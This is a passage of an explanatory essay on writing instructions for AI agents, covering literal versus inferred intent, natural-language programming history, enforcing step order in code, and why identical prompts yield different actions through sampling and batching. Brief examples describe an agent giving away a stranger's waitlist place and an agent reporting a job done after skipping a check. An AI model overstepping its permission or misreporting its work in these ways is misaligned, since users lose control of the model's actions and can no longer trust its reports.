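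The age of the models is a greater limitation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and according to OpenAI, the much newer GPT-6 Astra already does roughly what the cost rule recommends. AmbiK is weak evidence of how often a current agent notices a gap. It is better evidence that noticing a gap is a separate skill from carrying out a clear instruction, and that a model can lack this skill without seeming unsure. It also does not cover coding agents that work for hours, which may discover that a detail is missing long after the person who could supply it has stopped watching.

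### Wanting something and permitting it

Literalists object that an agent that infers what people want may do things nobody authorised, even when it infers correctly. The gym agent understood that Andrew wanted to be higher on the waiting list, but Andrew had no right to give away a stranger's place.

A supporter of the second view can reply that the limits on a request are part of what the person meant. Anthropic's account of helpfulness includes some of this. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. The inferred goal justifies telling the user about those bugs, which is a much smaller step than changing the user's code.

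Considering intent can also lead an agent to follow a rule that looks odd. Anthropic imagines an airline that tells its customer service agent not to discuss the weather, even if a customer asks. Out of context, this could seem like withholding useful information. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to appear to be predicting delays, and would obey. Similarly, an agent that understands why the bank checks identity has less reason to waive the check for a customer who merely seems genuine.

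Still, an agent can misjudge where its permission ends, so both companies want extra care with actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI asks its models to minimize irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones, act in proportion to the task and avoid bad surprises, while finishing the job efficiently. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an expense-management agent that finds a company is spending too much on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations first. The agent can look for savings on its own, because a mistaken recommendation does little harm.

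Asking for confirmation answers the objection well when risky actions are few and easy to recognise. It works less well when there are many, because someone who approves forty requests a day will probably stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with read-only permission and has to ask before it changes code or systems. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks, which reduces interruptions but also removes the check from anything they considered routine when they granted it.

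### Guesses that nobody can foresee

The other main objection is that nobody can tell in advance what an agent will infer. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee, but it concedes that judgement makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It favours firm rules where errors would be severe enough to make predictability critical.

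Grice's theory partly supports the literalists. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that he "hasn't been to prison yet". This could mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepted that the list of possible explanations for an implicature may be open, with nothing to settle which is right. If two people who know each other can be unsure what a remark implies, a manager can't expect to predict every inference an agent will draw from a page of instructions.

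OpenAI tries to limit the problem by deciding in advance which defaults a model may drop based on what it infers the user wants. Under the Model Spec, a model asked to talk like a realistic pirate may ignore the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentioned it. The model may drop other defaults, including truthfulness, only when explicitly instructed to. OpenAI explains that these defaults shouldn't "quietly drift", and that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. A business could do something similar by letting an agent infer the tone of an email but never the recipient. This combines the first two views, and seems better than applying either to everything.

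The usual reply for the inferences that remain is that the agent should state its assumptions. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The rule is only a guideline, so context alone can override it. When an agent follows it, the writer gets back much of what literalists value. A writer who reads "I used the invoice dated March, not the one for work done in March" can see which phrase was unclear and what to change. The writer still can't predict how the agent will first interpret an unclear phrase, but can reword it so the agent doesn't have to guess again.

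However, an agent can only report the assumptions it notices. If it never considers the invoice for work done in March, it has no assumption to report, and its summary will read exactly like that of an agent that found only one invoice in the folder.

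## The case for putting the order of steps in code

In the invoice example, nothing stops the model from emailing the customer before checking the total. Supporters of the third view would prevent this by having program code decide which step comes next. The model would handle only the parts that need judgement, such as finding the total on an invoice with an unfamiliar layout.

A procedure's control flow is what programmers call the rules for which steps run, in what order, under which conditions and how many times. In *Reliable AI agents need deterministic control flow in software, not better prompts*, bsuh argues that anyone who has resorted to writing "MANDATORY" or "DO NOT SKIP" has reached the limit of what prompting can do. bsuh supports this with an analogy rather than measurements, comparing prompting to a programming language in which statements are only suggestions and functions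 can falsely report success.

### An argument older than agents

In the 1960s, computer scientists argued about using English as a programming language. Jean Sammet (1966), in *The use of English as a programming language*, made a "personal plea" for programming in English or any other natural language. Halpern (1967), in *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming*, doubted that a notation modelled on mathematics would solve any pressing problem in practical programming, though he also often disagreed with other advocates of natural-language programming.

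I. D. Hill argued against instructing computers in English in 1972. One of his examples of ambiguity was a request, during a fuel shortage, to "take advantage of your secretary between the hours of 12 and 2". Kessell (1976), in *COBOL Language Implementation via English*, repeated the example and asked whether anybody would say such a thing to a computer. He added that people understand "John shot the girl with long hair" because they know that hair isn't normally a projectile. Kessell thought teaching a computer that much about the world was not feasible, so he proposed limiting each system to one subject.

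Language models have largely removed that obstacle, and a current model would have no trouble with the girl or the secretary. But a model can't tell from general knowledge which invoice a manager means by "the March invoice", so Hill's objection still holds in a narrower form.

Kessell's own system, CLIVE, asked the user questions in English and turned the answers into a program in COBOL, a business programming language. In his sample conversation, the user wants a list of married male employees who earn less than $100 a week. When the user asks what CLIVE has assumed, it lists its assumptions, including that weekly salary is hours worked multiplied by the hourly rate. Once the user agrees, a fixed program does the work. Kessell recommended English as an aid to programming, a more modest proposal than Sammet's.

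### What notation rules out

Dijkstra (1978), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, argued that formal notation helps people avoid nonsense as well as ambiguity, though many blamed it when computers obeyed instructions containing obvious mistakes. A formal text has to follow only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought English feels natural largely because people can easily use it to write statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

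"Five times a number plus two" is ambiguous. If the number is three, the answer could be 17 or 25. In algebra the writer has to choose between 5*x* + 2 and 5(*x* + 2). Similarly, a procedure written in English can include "email the customer the corrected total" and still sound fine when it has no step for correcting the total. A program that uses a corrected total before any line has produced one will normally stop with an error, and in many languages it won't start.

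A program that sends the email before checking the total is still valid, and Dijkstra accepted that computers would carry out nonsensical instructions even in a good programming language. But a programmer can make the email function require the result of the check, so that trying to send the email first causes an error. Written English can't enforce the order this way, because a sentence about emailing the customer makes sense wherever it appears.

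Dijkstra also doubted that English would save people work. Communicating with a machine takes effort on top of the task, and he warned that changing the means of communication can add work on both sides. The long additions to the hiring procedure in the IBM Japan study suggest his doubt was reasonable.

Dijkstra's predictions have had mixed results. He suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to use as to make, yet plenty of people now use them without training. He also guessed that if English had been the only way to instruct computers, computer science would have consisted mainly of working back to a well-defined formal system, which he expected to take a few thousand years. Some companies that sell agents are already doing something like this.

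In *Programming a computer in English*, John McCarthy (1990) compared COBOL, which imitates English sentences, to "a tank controlled by reins and spurs". He thought notation was better for many features of programs, but that people could explain some aspects of a procedure to each other much more conveniently in ordinary language. He thought ordinary language got its strength from things like common sense and references to the past, and little from its grammar. People who favour code for agents now divide the work between code and English in much the same way.

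### What people leave out

Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, studied how people write procedures without being given a notation. At IBM, 14 students with no computing experience wrote instructions for a new clerk who had to search or update three personnel files. For each of the two simplest tasks, the students together left out only one necessary action. For the hardest search, which combined two alternative sets of criteria, they left out 54, or nearly four per student. The students sometimes wrote "if", but none ever wrote what to do if the condition was false.

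Miller also showed about two dozen other people a fragment of one student's procedure, which told the clerk to see if a person was over 50 and then write the name on a list. Almost all of them knew to go on to the next person if somebody was younger. Miller compares this to the instruction to rinse and repeat on shampoo labels, which almost everyone knows not to follow forever.

This small experiment gives some support to both sides. If people rarely write complete control flow in English, the SOPs they give to agents probably lack it too. But readers with ordinary experience can fill in much of what is missing. Someone who favours code would ask whether an agent fills it in the same way every time.

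### The recipe as a prompt and as a program

Imagine a kitchen machine that can take slices of bread, photograph them, weigh them, spread things on them and press them together. As a prompt, the sandwich recipe might be:

> Take two slices of bread and check that they are fit to eat. Spread peanut butter on one slice and jelly on the other. Then put the slices together with the spreads facing inwards. Do not skip any step.

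The model chooses which tool to use and when. In the pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) below, the code makes those choices and calls the model once.

```
slice_1, slice_2 = take_slices(2)

answer = ask_model("Is this bread fit to eat? Reply yes or no.",
                   photo(slice_1, slice_2))
if answer is not "yes":
    stop("Please check the bread.")

for each (topping, slice) in [(peanut butter, slice_1), (jelly, slice_2)]:
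    spread(topping, slice)
    if weight(slice) has not gone up:
        stop("No " + topping + " came out.")

close(slice_1, slice_2, spreads facing inwards)
```

| Failure | With the prompt | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| The jelly never goes on, but the machine closes the sandwich. | Possible | Impossible |
| The machine closes the sandwich before adding the jelly. | Possible | Impossible |
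| Nobody checks the bread. | Possible | Impossible |
| The model decides that mouldy bread is fine. | Possible | Possible |
| The person eating is allergic to nuts. | The agent may think to ask. | The program never asks. |
| The loaf is unsliced. | The agent may find a way round it. | The program fails or stops. |

"Impossible" assumes that the code is correct, the machine works, and the model has no tools of its own. In the program, the model gets a photograph and returns an answer, so it can't close the sandwich early. If it could also operate the press, the order would again be up to the model, regardless of the surrounding code.

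The program makes sure the bread check happens, but not that the model does it well. The model could miss a patch of mould, or pass a slice on one run and reject the same slice on the next. An answer like "yes, apart from the green bit" would at least stop the program, because it isn't exactly "yes".

Code can sometimes take over part of the judgement too. For the invoice, the model could copy the total from each document, and the program could compare the two numbers. The model could no longer skip the comparison, though it could still copy a figure wrongly. Usually this would only cause a false alarm, but occasionally the wrong figure might match the other total, and the customer would get an incorrect invoice even though every step had been completed.

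### Agent Script and a design from AWS

Salesforce, a business software company, has a platform called Agentforce for building agents. In its earlier design, the model chose the topic closest to the customer's request and then picked actions one at a time. Builders had no way to make one action always follow another. According to Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents*, they tried to compensate by writing prompts full of "always" and "only". The company writes, without giving a source, that agents follow such instructions 95% of the time, and that this isn't good enough for tasks like order returns.

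Salesforce then introduced Agent Script, a language that mixes code and English in the same set of instructions. As Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics* explains, instructions marked with an arrow (`->`) run the same way every time. They can run actions, set variables and choose between branches. Instructions marked with a vertical bar (`|`) are written in English, and the model interprets them and decides how to respond to the customer.

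The code also assembles the prompt. Salesforce (2026) describes using variables, conditions and the state of the conversation to determine what the model sees. In a refund script, for example, code could look up the order, check whether the returns deadline has passed and, if it has, send the model only the instructions for late returns. The model would be unlikely to apply the rule for on-time returns, because that rule wouldn't be in its prompt.

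A user who doesn't want to write code can type "Always run account lookup immediately", and the editor offers to convert it into Agent Script. As in CLIVE, software interprets the English before the agent starts work, and the user can inspect the result. If the software misinterprets the sentence, a reviewer can find the mistake in the script.

Companies don't have to script everything. Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, places Agent Script at the top of six levels of control, the lowest of which has no written instructions. The company's pages are good evidence of how Agent Script works, but not that it reduces mistakes, because Salesforce reports no comparison with agents that don't use it. Its promise that agents keep "100%" of their intelligence and creativity is advertising.

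Amazon's cloud business, AWS, focuses more on limiting what an agent can do. AWS's *Predictable task execution* recommends giving each agent one narrow job, checking its inputs and requiring its output in a fixed format. It also recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs, with more human oversight for riskier or less reversible actions. For example, an agent could read an invoice and return the total without access to email, so it couldn't contact the customer even if it completely misunderstood its instructions. AWS warns that agents tend to take on more tasks over time, so one misinterpretation can affect several tasks.

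### Where code falls short

A program for checking invoices will eventually receive one in two currencies. Without a rule to stop when something doesn't fit, it may compare pounds with euros as if they were the same currency. With such a rule, it can pass the invoice to a person, but it won't save much work if it does that with half the invoices. An agent with more freedom might notice the problem and convert the amounts.

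Code can also be precise and wrong. Miller wrote instructions for packing Christmas decorations in both English and code. The English version has four sentences, including "Stop at 5:00 PM if not finished" and a final reminder to pack only unbroken decorations. The program has about twenty lines, and a broken decoration can never reach the line that packs it. But if its loops work in the ordinary way, the program checks the clock only after filling all 200 boxes, a mistake hardly anyone would make when following the English version.

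Another difficulty is that organisations already have their procedures in English. Haldar points out that businesses usually document their work in SOPs and rarely in flowcharts. Someone would have to translate those SOPs into code and update the code whenever a policy changed, and the managers who understand the policy often couldn't check the translation. Haldar also finds that very few companies can state the exact steps and decisions in their work, which is as much a problem for a detailed prompt as for code.

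Haldar proposes defining good results with a set of example inputs and ideal outputs, and judging the agent by its score on them. This makes sense for a sales report, but it works less well for the bank's change of address, because the new address looks the same whether or not anyone checked the customer's identity.

Some instructions have no practical equivalent in code. Haldar's example is asking an agent to look at a change to a program and describe it briefly in the house style. No traditional script could do this, because nobody can reduce "succinct but descriptive" to a formal rule. Supporters of putting the order of steps in code would still give this step to a model, and their program would make sure that the description exists before the change goes any further.

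The order of steps is harder to put in code when it depends on judgement. Suppose a support agent should apologise before asking for an order number, but only if the customer is upset. The program can use the model to judge whether the customer is upset, then follow a set sequence of steps for each answer. But whenever the model misjudges the customer's mood, the program will follow the wrong sequence.

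### English as program text

Some developers keep the procedure in English but treat it like code. *English as a programming language*, Apache Magpie's guide for people who write skills for agents, treats the words in a skill or prompt as the program. It therefore recommends that a second person review them for ambiguity and missing cases. The team should also keep them in version control, which records every change, and test them on many examples before relying on them. The guide advises keeping shared rules in one place, because separate copies become inconsistent over time. AWS also recommends keeping versions of prompts and comparing a new version with the old one before switching to it.

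The Magpie guide contrasts "Handle old issues" with a more specific instruction. The specific version defines a stale issue as one with no comment for 90 days and no "pinned" label, and tells the agent to draft a comment but not post it. Literalists recommend this kind of rewriting, and here it is combined with a programmer's procedures for checking it.

These habits are useful and take much less work than rewriting an SOP in code. But they don't provide the protection Dijkstra valued in notation, because no rule rejects a bad English sentence before the agent acts on it. As the guide acknowledges, when a vague phrase fails, the agent still produces something plausible, so the failure is easy to miss. Version control of the prompt isn't enough either, because a new model can respond differently to an old prompt, as Opus 4.7 did. A team also needs to record which model it tested.

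The guide's advice to treat odd results from a vague prompt as a bug in the wording, rather than blame the tool, is good. But if the instruction is clear and the agent skips it on one run in twenty, a reviewer won't find anything in the wording to fix.

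## Why the same instruction can produce different actions

An agent may skip a clear step on one run in twenty, even though the instruction is the same every time. This is partly because a language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and the choice of each token usually involves some chance.

### How a model picks the next token

A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). At each step it takes in all the text so far, including the instruction, any tool results and its own output, and calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are s_1 to s_K and the temperature is T, the probability of token i is:

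```
p_i = exp(s_i / T) / [exp(s_1 / T) + exp(s_2 / T) + ... + exp(s_K / T)]
```

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Software called the decoder then picks a token.

Suppose an agent running the kitchen machine has a closed jar of peanut butter and is choosing between three actions. "Open the jar" scores 2.0, "spread" scores 1.9 and "slice" scores 0. (Each action would take several tokens, but treating it as one keeps the arithmetic short.) At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 6.69 and 1, which add up to 15.08, so the probabilities are about 49, 44 and 7 per cent. The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.49 the agent opens the jar, between 0.49 and 0.93 it tries to spread peanut butter from the closed jar, and above 0.93 it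 slices.

| Temperature | Open the jar | Spread | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| 1 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| 2 | 43% | 41% | 16% |

Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, but it gets rid of unlikely choices much faster than ones that score close to the highest. At 0.1 the agent practically never slices, yet it still tries to spread in about a quarter of runs. The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so software that offers this setting usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

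Even the random draw is repeatable in principle. A computer normally calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers in the same order. If the probabilities are also the same, the decoder will pick the same tokens.

Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference can change everything after it. Even if the most likely token has a 99 per cent probability at each of 200 steps, only about 13 per cent of runs will choose it every time. Most differences will be harmless, such as "this total" instead of "the total". Models that reason before they act have more chances to diverge, because the reasoning is a long series of tokens.

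### Leading models no longer have a temperature setting

Setting the temperature to 0 used to be the obvious way to make a model more repeatable, but some leading models don't allow it. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting from requests to its GPT-6 models unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, though cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna do. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out, as they did for Fable 5.1, and warns that some values cause an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that model's temperature must be 1 or unset.

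Restrictions on the temperature setting began before the current models. In *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, someone posted an error message showing that GPT-5 mini supported only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, lists the removal of temperature among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic has also removed a setting that let developers force the model to call a particular tool. Fable 5 supported it, but Fable 5.2 returns an error. The guide recommends naming the tool in the instruction instead. Developers who relied on the setting to guarantee a step now have to ask for it in English or run the step from their own code.

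Some services let users set a seed to make a model's responses repeatable. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a fixed seed does this only on a best-effort basis, so the responses may still differ.

### Why temperature 0 was never a guarantee

Greedy decoding involves no draw, so identical scores would always give identical text. The trouble is that a server may not calculate identical scores.

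Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round as they go, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant figures would add 1,000 and 4 to get 1,004, which it would round to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true answer of zero.

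Such tiny errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example much like the closed jar. On one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another run of the same question, on a differently configured system, "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding picked a different word each time, and the two answers diverged from there.

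A GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs these models, divides a sum among many cores and can combine their results in whatever order they finish. This is a common explanation for why the order of addition changes, and Yuan and colleagues give it too. But the routines that models typically use to generate text don't add numbers this way. When Horace He tested the idea by multiplying the same two grids of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical down to the last digit.

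He traced most of the variation to other people's requests. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The GPU's low-level routines, called kernels, split up the sums differently for small and large batches so that all the cores have work to do. As a result, the server can add up the numbers for the same request in a different order. He calls a kernel batch-invariant if its result for a request doesn't depend on batch size, and the standard kernels aren't.

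A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers, so engineers can truthfully call it deterministic. But a user can't see or control the other requests, and gets answers that vary. Horace He concluded that changing load is the main reason nearly all commercial model services vary at temperature 0. Servers that use chips other than GPUs have the same problem, because they also process requests in batches.

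### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

He measured the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

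Replacing the kernels removed the variation completely, which is strong evidence for He's explanation. The result is much weaker evidence about how often an agent would behave differently. The count of 80 includes any difference in wording, and the first split didn't change the facts, because Queens is part of New York City. Only measurements of whole agent runs can establish how often a different token leads to a different action.

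The fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a kernel processing 1,000 items might normally split them into four lots of 250, or into a different number of lots if more cores are free. He's version always uses lots of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last one. This keeps the boundaries fixed but may leave some cores idle. On a test with 1,000 short requests to a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved one took 42.

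Others soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Developers turn the mode on with one option when starting the server. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test. The deterministic mode was about 34 per cent slower on average than the normal mode with the two faster of the three attention kernels tested. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. It didn't then support mixture-of-experts models, a common type of large model that uses only part of its network for each token.

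SGLang also lets a developer set a seed for each request, so the same request and seed produce the same output even at temperatures above 0, where sampling is random.

Yuan and colleagues tried a different remedy, using more precise numbers to make the rounding errors smaller. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In the worst case, with the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth over three points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. With 32-bit numbers, it fell to zero on AIME and 0.12 points on the larger set. Using 32-bit numbers nearly solves the problem without fixing the order of addition,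 but they take up twice the memory. Yuan and colleagues save some of that memory by storing the model in 16 bits and doing the calculations in 32.

By 2026, people who run an open model on their own servers can get repeatable output if they accept slower responses, but people who pay for a leading commercial model generally can't.

### Close choices are the exposed ones

Batching affects some tokens more than others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models small enough for a single GPU and changed the batch size and the other questions in the batch. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. An agent that is 99.9 per cent certain to open the order next will almost always do so however busy the server is, but an agent that gives two tool calls similar probabilities may choose differently as the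 server's load changes.

Fu and colleagues suggest that developers might use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how much a task's results would vary between runs. This would also help them find weak points in a procedure, because when two options are almost equally likely at a tool call, the agent could easily have done something else. However, OpenAI tells developers to remove the option for viewing token probabilities, as well as the temperature setting, when a GPT-6 model is reasoning, so developers who use GPT-6 Astra have to repeat the run to measure this variation.

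### From one token to a different action

In an ordinary chat, a changed token usually means a changed phrase. In an agent, it can change what happens next. Suppose the invoice agent has read the March invoice and is about to write a tool call. Two runs begin with the same characters and then differ at one token:

```
{"tool": "open_order", "order": "4471"}
{"tool": "send_email", "attachment": "march_invoice"}
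```

On the first run, the program opens the order and adds its contents to the text the model receives next. That text now includes an invoice for £540 and an order for £500, so the model will probably report the difference. On the second run, the program sends the email and adds a confirmation. The text now includes a record of a sent email and no sign of a problem, so the model may well finish by reporting that the job is done. The random choice of that first token is enough to make the two runs end very differently, even if nothing after it is random.

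Hydari and Iqbal identify several layers of the agent's loop where variation can enter, and developers need different measures to control each one.

| Layer | What can differ | Example with the invoice | What would keep it the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The number drawn for each token | "open" on one run, "send" on the next | A fixed seed, or greedy decoding |
| Serving | Batch size, hardware or model version | Two nearly tied tool calls swap places on a busy afternoon | Batch-invariant kernels and a fixed model version |
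| Context | The text the program gives the model | A search adds an old complaint from the customer | Saving the exact text and using it again |
| Orchestration | How the program handles the output | A slow reply causes a timeout, and the program tries again | The same program, settings and timing |
| Environment | What the tools return | A colleague corrects the order at lunchtime | Recorded tool results |

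Of these causes, only sampling is deliberately random. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to 0 doesn't stop a colleague from editing the order or a search from returning a different document. The person who wrote the instruction may not be able to tell which cause was responsible, because in every case the same instruction led to a different action.

Variation caused by the environment is often desirable. If the order has changed since yesterday, the agent ought to act differently. A test of whether an agent is erratic should therefore use recorded tool results, so that any remaining differences come from the agent itself.

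To find the cause of a bad run, developers need more than the final answer. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the text given to the model, its output, the action the program took based on that output, the tool's result and any retries. In the invoice agent's case, a developer could then see that both runs had the same input before the tool call. That would rule out the context and the environment at that point, leaving sampling or serving as the likely cause.

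### Repeatable and still wrong

Even if a developer controls all five layers and the agent always responds to the same input in the same way, the agent can still be wrong. For example, it can misread "the March invoice" the same way on every run. Similarly, Hydari and Iqbal write that greedy decoding can be useful when repeatability matters but can also produce repetitive text.

A deterministic agent's mistakes are easier to find and investigate because a developer can reproduce them. But five runs on the same invoice will give the same result, so the writer has to try different invoices to find out how often the agent fails. Determinism may also leave just as many customers affected, since invoices differ in normal use and an agent that used to skip the check on one run in twenty might now skip it for one customer in twenty.

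Small changes to the wording can also have abrupt effects. In the kitchen example, suppose someone rewords a sentence of the instruction without changing its meaning, and the score for "open the jar" falls from 2.0 to 1.8. With sampling at temperature 1, the chance of "spread" rises from 44 to 49 per cent, which the writer probably wouldn't notice. With greedy decoding, the agent goes from never spreading first to always spreading first. Greedy decoding therefore makes an agent more consistent on identical instructions but can make it far more sensitive to rewording.

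If an agent is deterministic, a writer can predict its second run from its first. But before the first run, and after every edit, the writer still has to guess how the model will read the words. Determinism therefore gives less support to literalists who might want to appeal to it, because they value being able to predict what an agent will do by reading its instructions.

Determinism matters less when code controls the order of steps, because the program enforces that order whichever token the model produces.

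### The argument for keeping the variation

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that making models deterministic is a mistake. They see a model as a range of possible outputs with different probabilities, and think a single fixed output hides most of what matters about it, including how uncertain the model is and how easily a paraphrase would change the answer. They are particularly concerned about safety tests, because a harmful response that occurs on one run in a hundred may not appear in a single greedy run. They also warn that once an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic model, it will work every time.

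Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four older language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They compared accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on reworded versions. A score of 1 would mean that rewording made no difference. Claude scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on the four tasks with greedy decoding, and between 0.85 and 0.91 with random sampling.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the greedy score came from one answer to each question, while the sampling score came from a majority vote among ten. Voting can cancel out occasional mistakes, so the improvement may come from the vote and is weak evidence about whether one randomly sampled answer is better than one greedy answer. The vote also reduces ten answers to one, which removes the variation that Joshi and colleagues want to preserve. Many of the models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama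 2, were also old by 2026.

A more basic problem is that Joshi and colleagues equate greedy decoding with the deterministic software from Thinking Machines Lab. SGLang's seeds show that the two are separate. With ten seeds, a developer can get ten different answers, take a vote, and get the same ten answers again tomorrow. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and object mainly to making them the norm.

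Their advice about testing is still good. A team that tests its agent once at temperature 0 and then deploys it with sampling hasn't tested it under the settings its customers will use. With an open model and recorded tool results, the team could run the invoice task with a hundred different seeds and count how many runs email the customer before opening the order. It could then replay one of the bad runs exactly and see which tokens had nearly equal probabilities when the agent chose to send the email.

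## How much of the variation comes from unclear wording

A team that runs the invoice task a hundred times and gets different behaviour will want to know whether to rewrite the instruction or change the model. This is hard to tell because unclear wording and chance in the model's choice of tokens produce the variation together. Suppose the folder holds a draft and a final invoice, and the wording leaves the agent equally likely to open either. Two runs will then open different invoices half the time. If the writer adds "use the final version" and the agent now opens it on 95 per cent of runs, two runs will differ only 9.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Clearer wording has removed most of the variation even though the model still picks its tokens partly by chance, and removing that chance instead would also have worked.

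### Comparing one run with another

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how consistently agents behave when they repeat the same task. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each did 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks ranged from sending Alice a message about a meeting to calculating the value of a shop's stock. All ten tools were simulated and always gave the same response to the same request, so the differences between runs came from the model and the servers running it. The models ran at a temperature of 1, the usual default.

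Yagubyan's tool sequence similarity compares the order in which two runs called their tools. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one list of tool names into the other:

```
similarity = 1 - (number of edits / length of the longer list)
```

A similarity score based on counting edits can treat a harmless swap as a bigger difference than a missing step. Suppose a sandwich recipe has four steps, each using its own tool: fetch the ingredients, add the peanut butter, add the jelly, and close the sandwich. If one run follows the recipe and another leaves out the jelly, the runs differ by one edit and their similarity is 0.75. If the second run instead adds the jelly before the peanut butter, the runs differ by two edits and their similarity is 0.5.

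Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the task's score is the average over all of them. If nine runs follow the recipe and one leaves out the jelly, the score is 0.95, so an agent can score very well and still skip an essential step on one run in ten.

Argument consistency compares the details inside the tool calls, such as the recipient of an email. At each step, it divides the number of details that two runs share by the number of distinct details across both runs. Suppose two runs send an email to the same person with the same subject but different text. They share two details out of four (the recipient, the subject and two versions of the text), so the score is 0.5, even if the texts differ by only one word.

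The average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Yagubyan concludes that agents mostly choose the same tools in the same order and vary in how they fill in the details. This is plausible, but the gap between the two numbers overstates how much more the arguments vary, because changing one word of an email makes the whole text count as different. As Yagubyan acknowledges, two runs that call different tools at the same step also normally score zero for arguments at that step, so the argument score partly reflects differences in tool sequence.

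### Vague requests and the rest

Four of the 19 tasks, such as "Get me ready for the investor call," were deliberately vague. They are mainly underspecified, though Yagubyan calls them ambiguous.

| Tasks | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Four vague tasks | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Fifteen clearer tasks | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Vague requests clearly went with more variation, but there was plenty on the clearer tasks too. If the four vague tasks had been as consistent as the other fifteen, average inconsistency would have fallen from about 0.32 to 0.28 in arguments and from about 0.13 to 0.11 in sequences. As a rough estimate, then, clearer wording could remove about 15 per cent of the variation in each. A test with more vague tasks would give a larger share, but even on the vague tasks alone it would be less than half.

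The estimate of wording's effect may still be too high, because the vague requests were for different tasks from the clear ones, and Yagubyan didn't test clear versions of them. There are many sensible ways to prepare somebody for an investor call, but only a few to book a 30-minute meeting with Bob at 2pm. A fairer test would give the agent a clear and an unclear version of each task, as Ivanova and colleagues did with their kitchen robot.

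Agents failed more often when the sequence of tools they used varied between runs. Yagubyan grouped each model's ten runs on each task and counted a group as stable if its sequence similarity was at least 0.90. Agents were correct on 90.2 per cent of runs in the stable groups and 61.2 per cent in the others. Argument consistency had no clear relationship with correctness, presumably because agents can word a search or an email in several ways that all work.

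The link between stable sequences and correct results comes partly from the scoring. Yagubyan marked a run as correct only if the agent had called every tool the task required, so an agent that sometimes left one out scored lower on both stability and correctness. Difficult tasks could also cause both unstable sequences and mistakes. The result is a good reason to look more closely at an agent whose sequence keeps changing, but it doesn't show that making the sequence more stable would make the agent correct more often.

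### Does wording matter more than the model?

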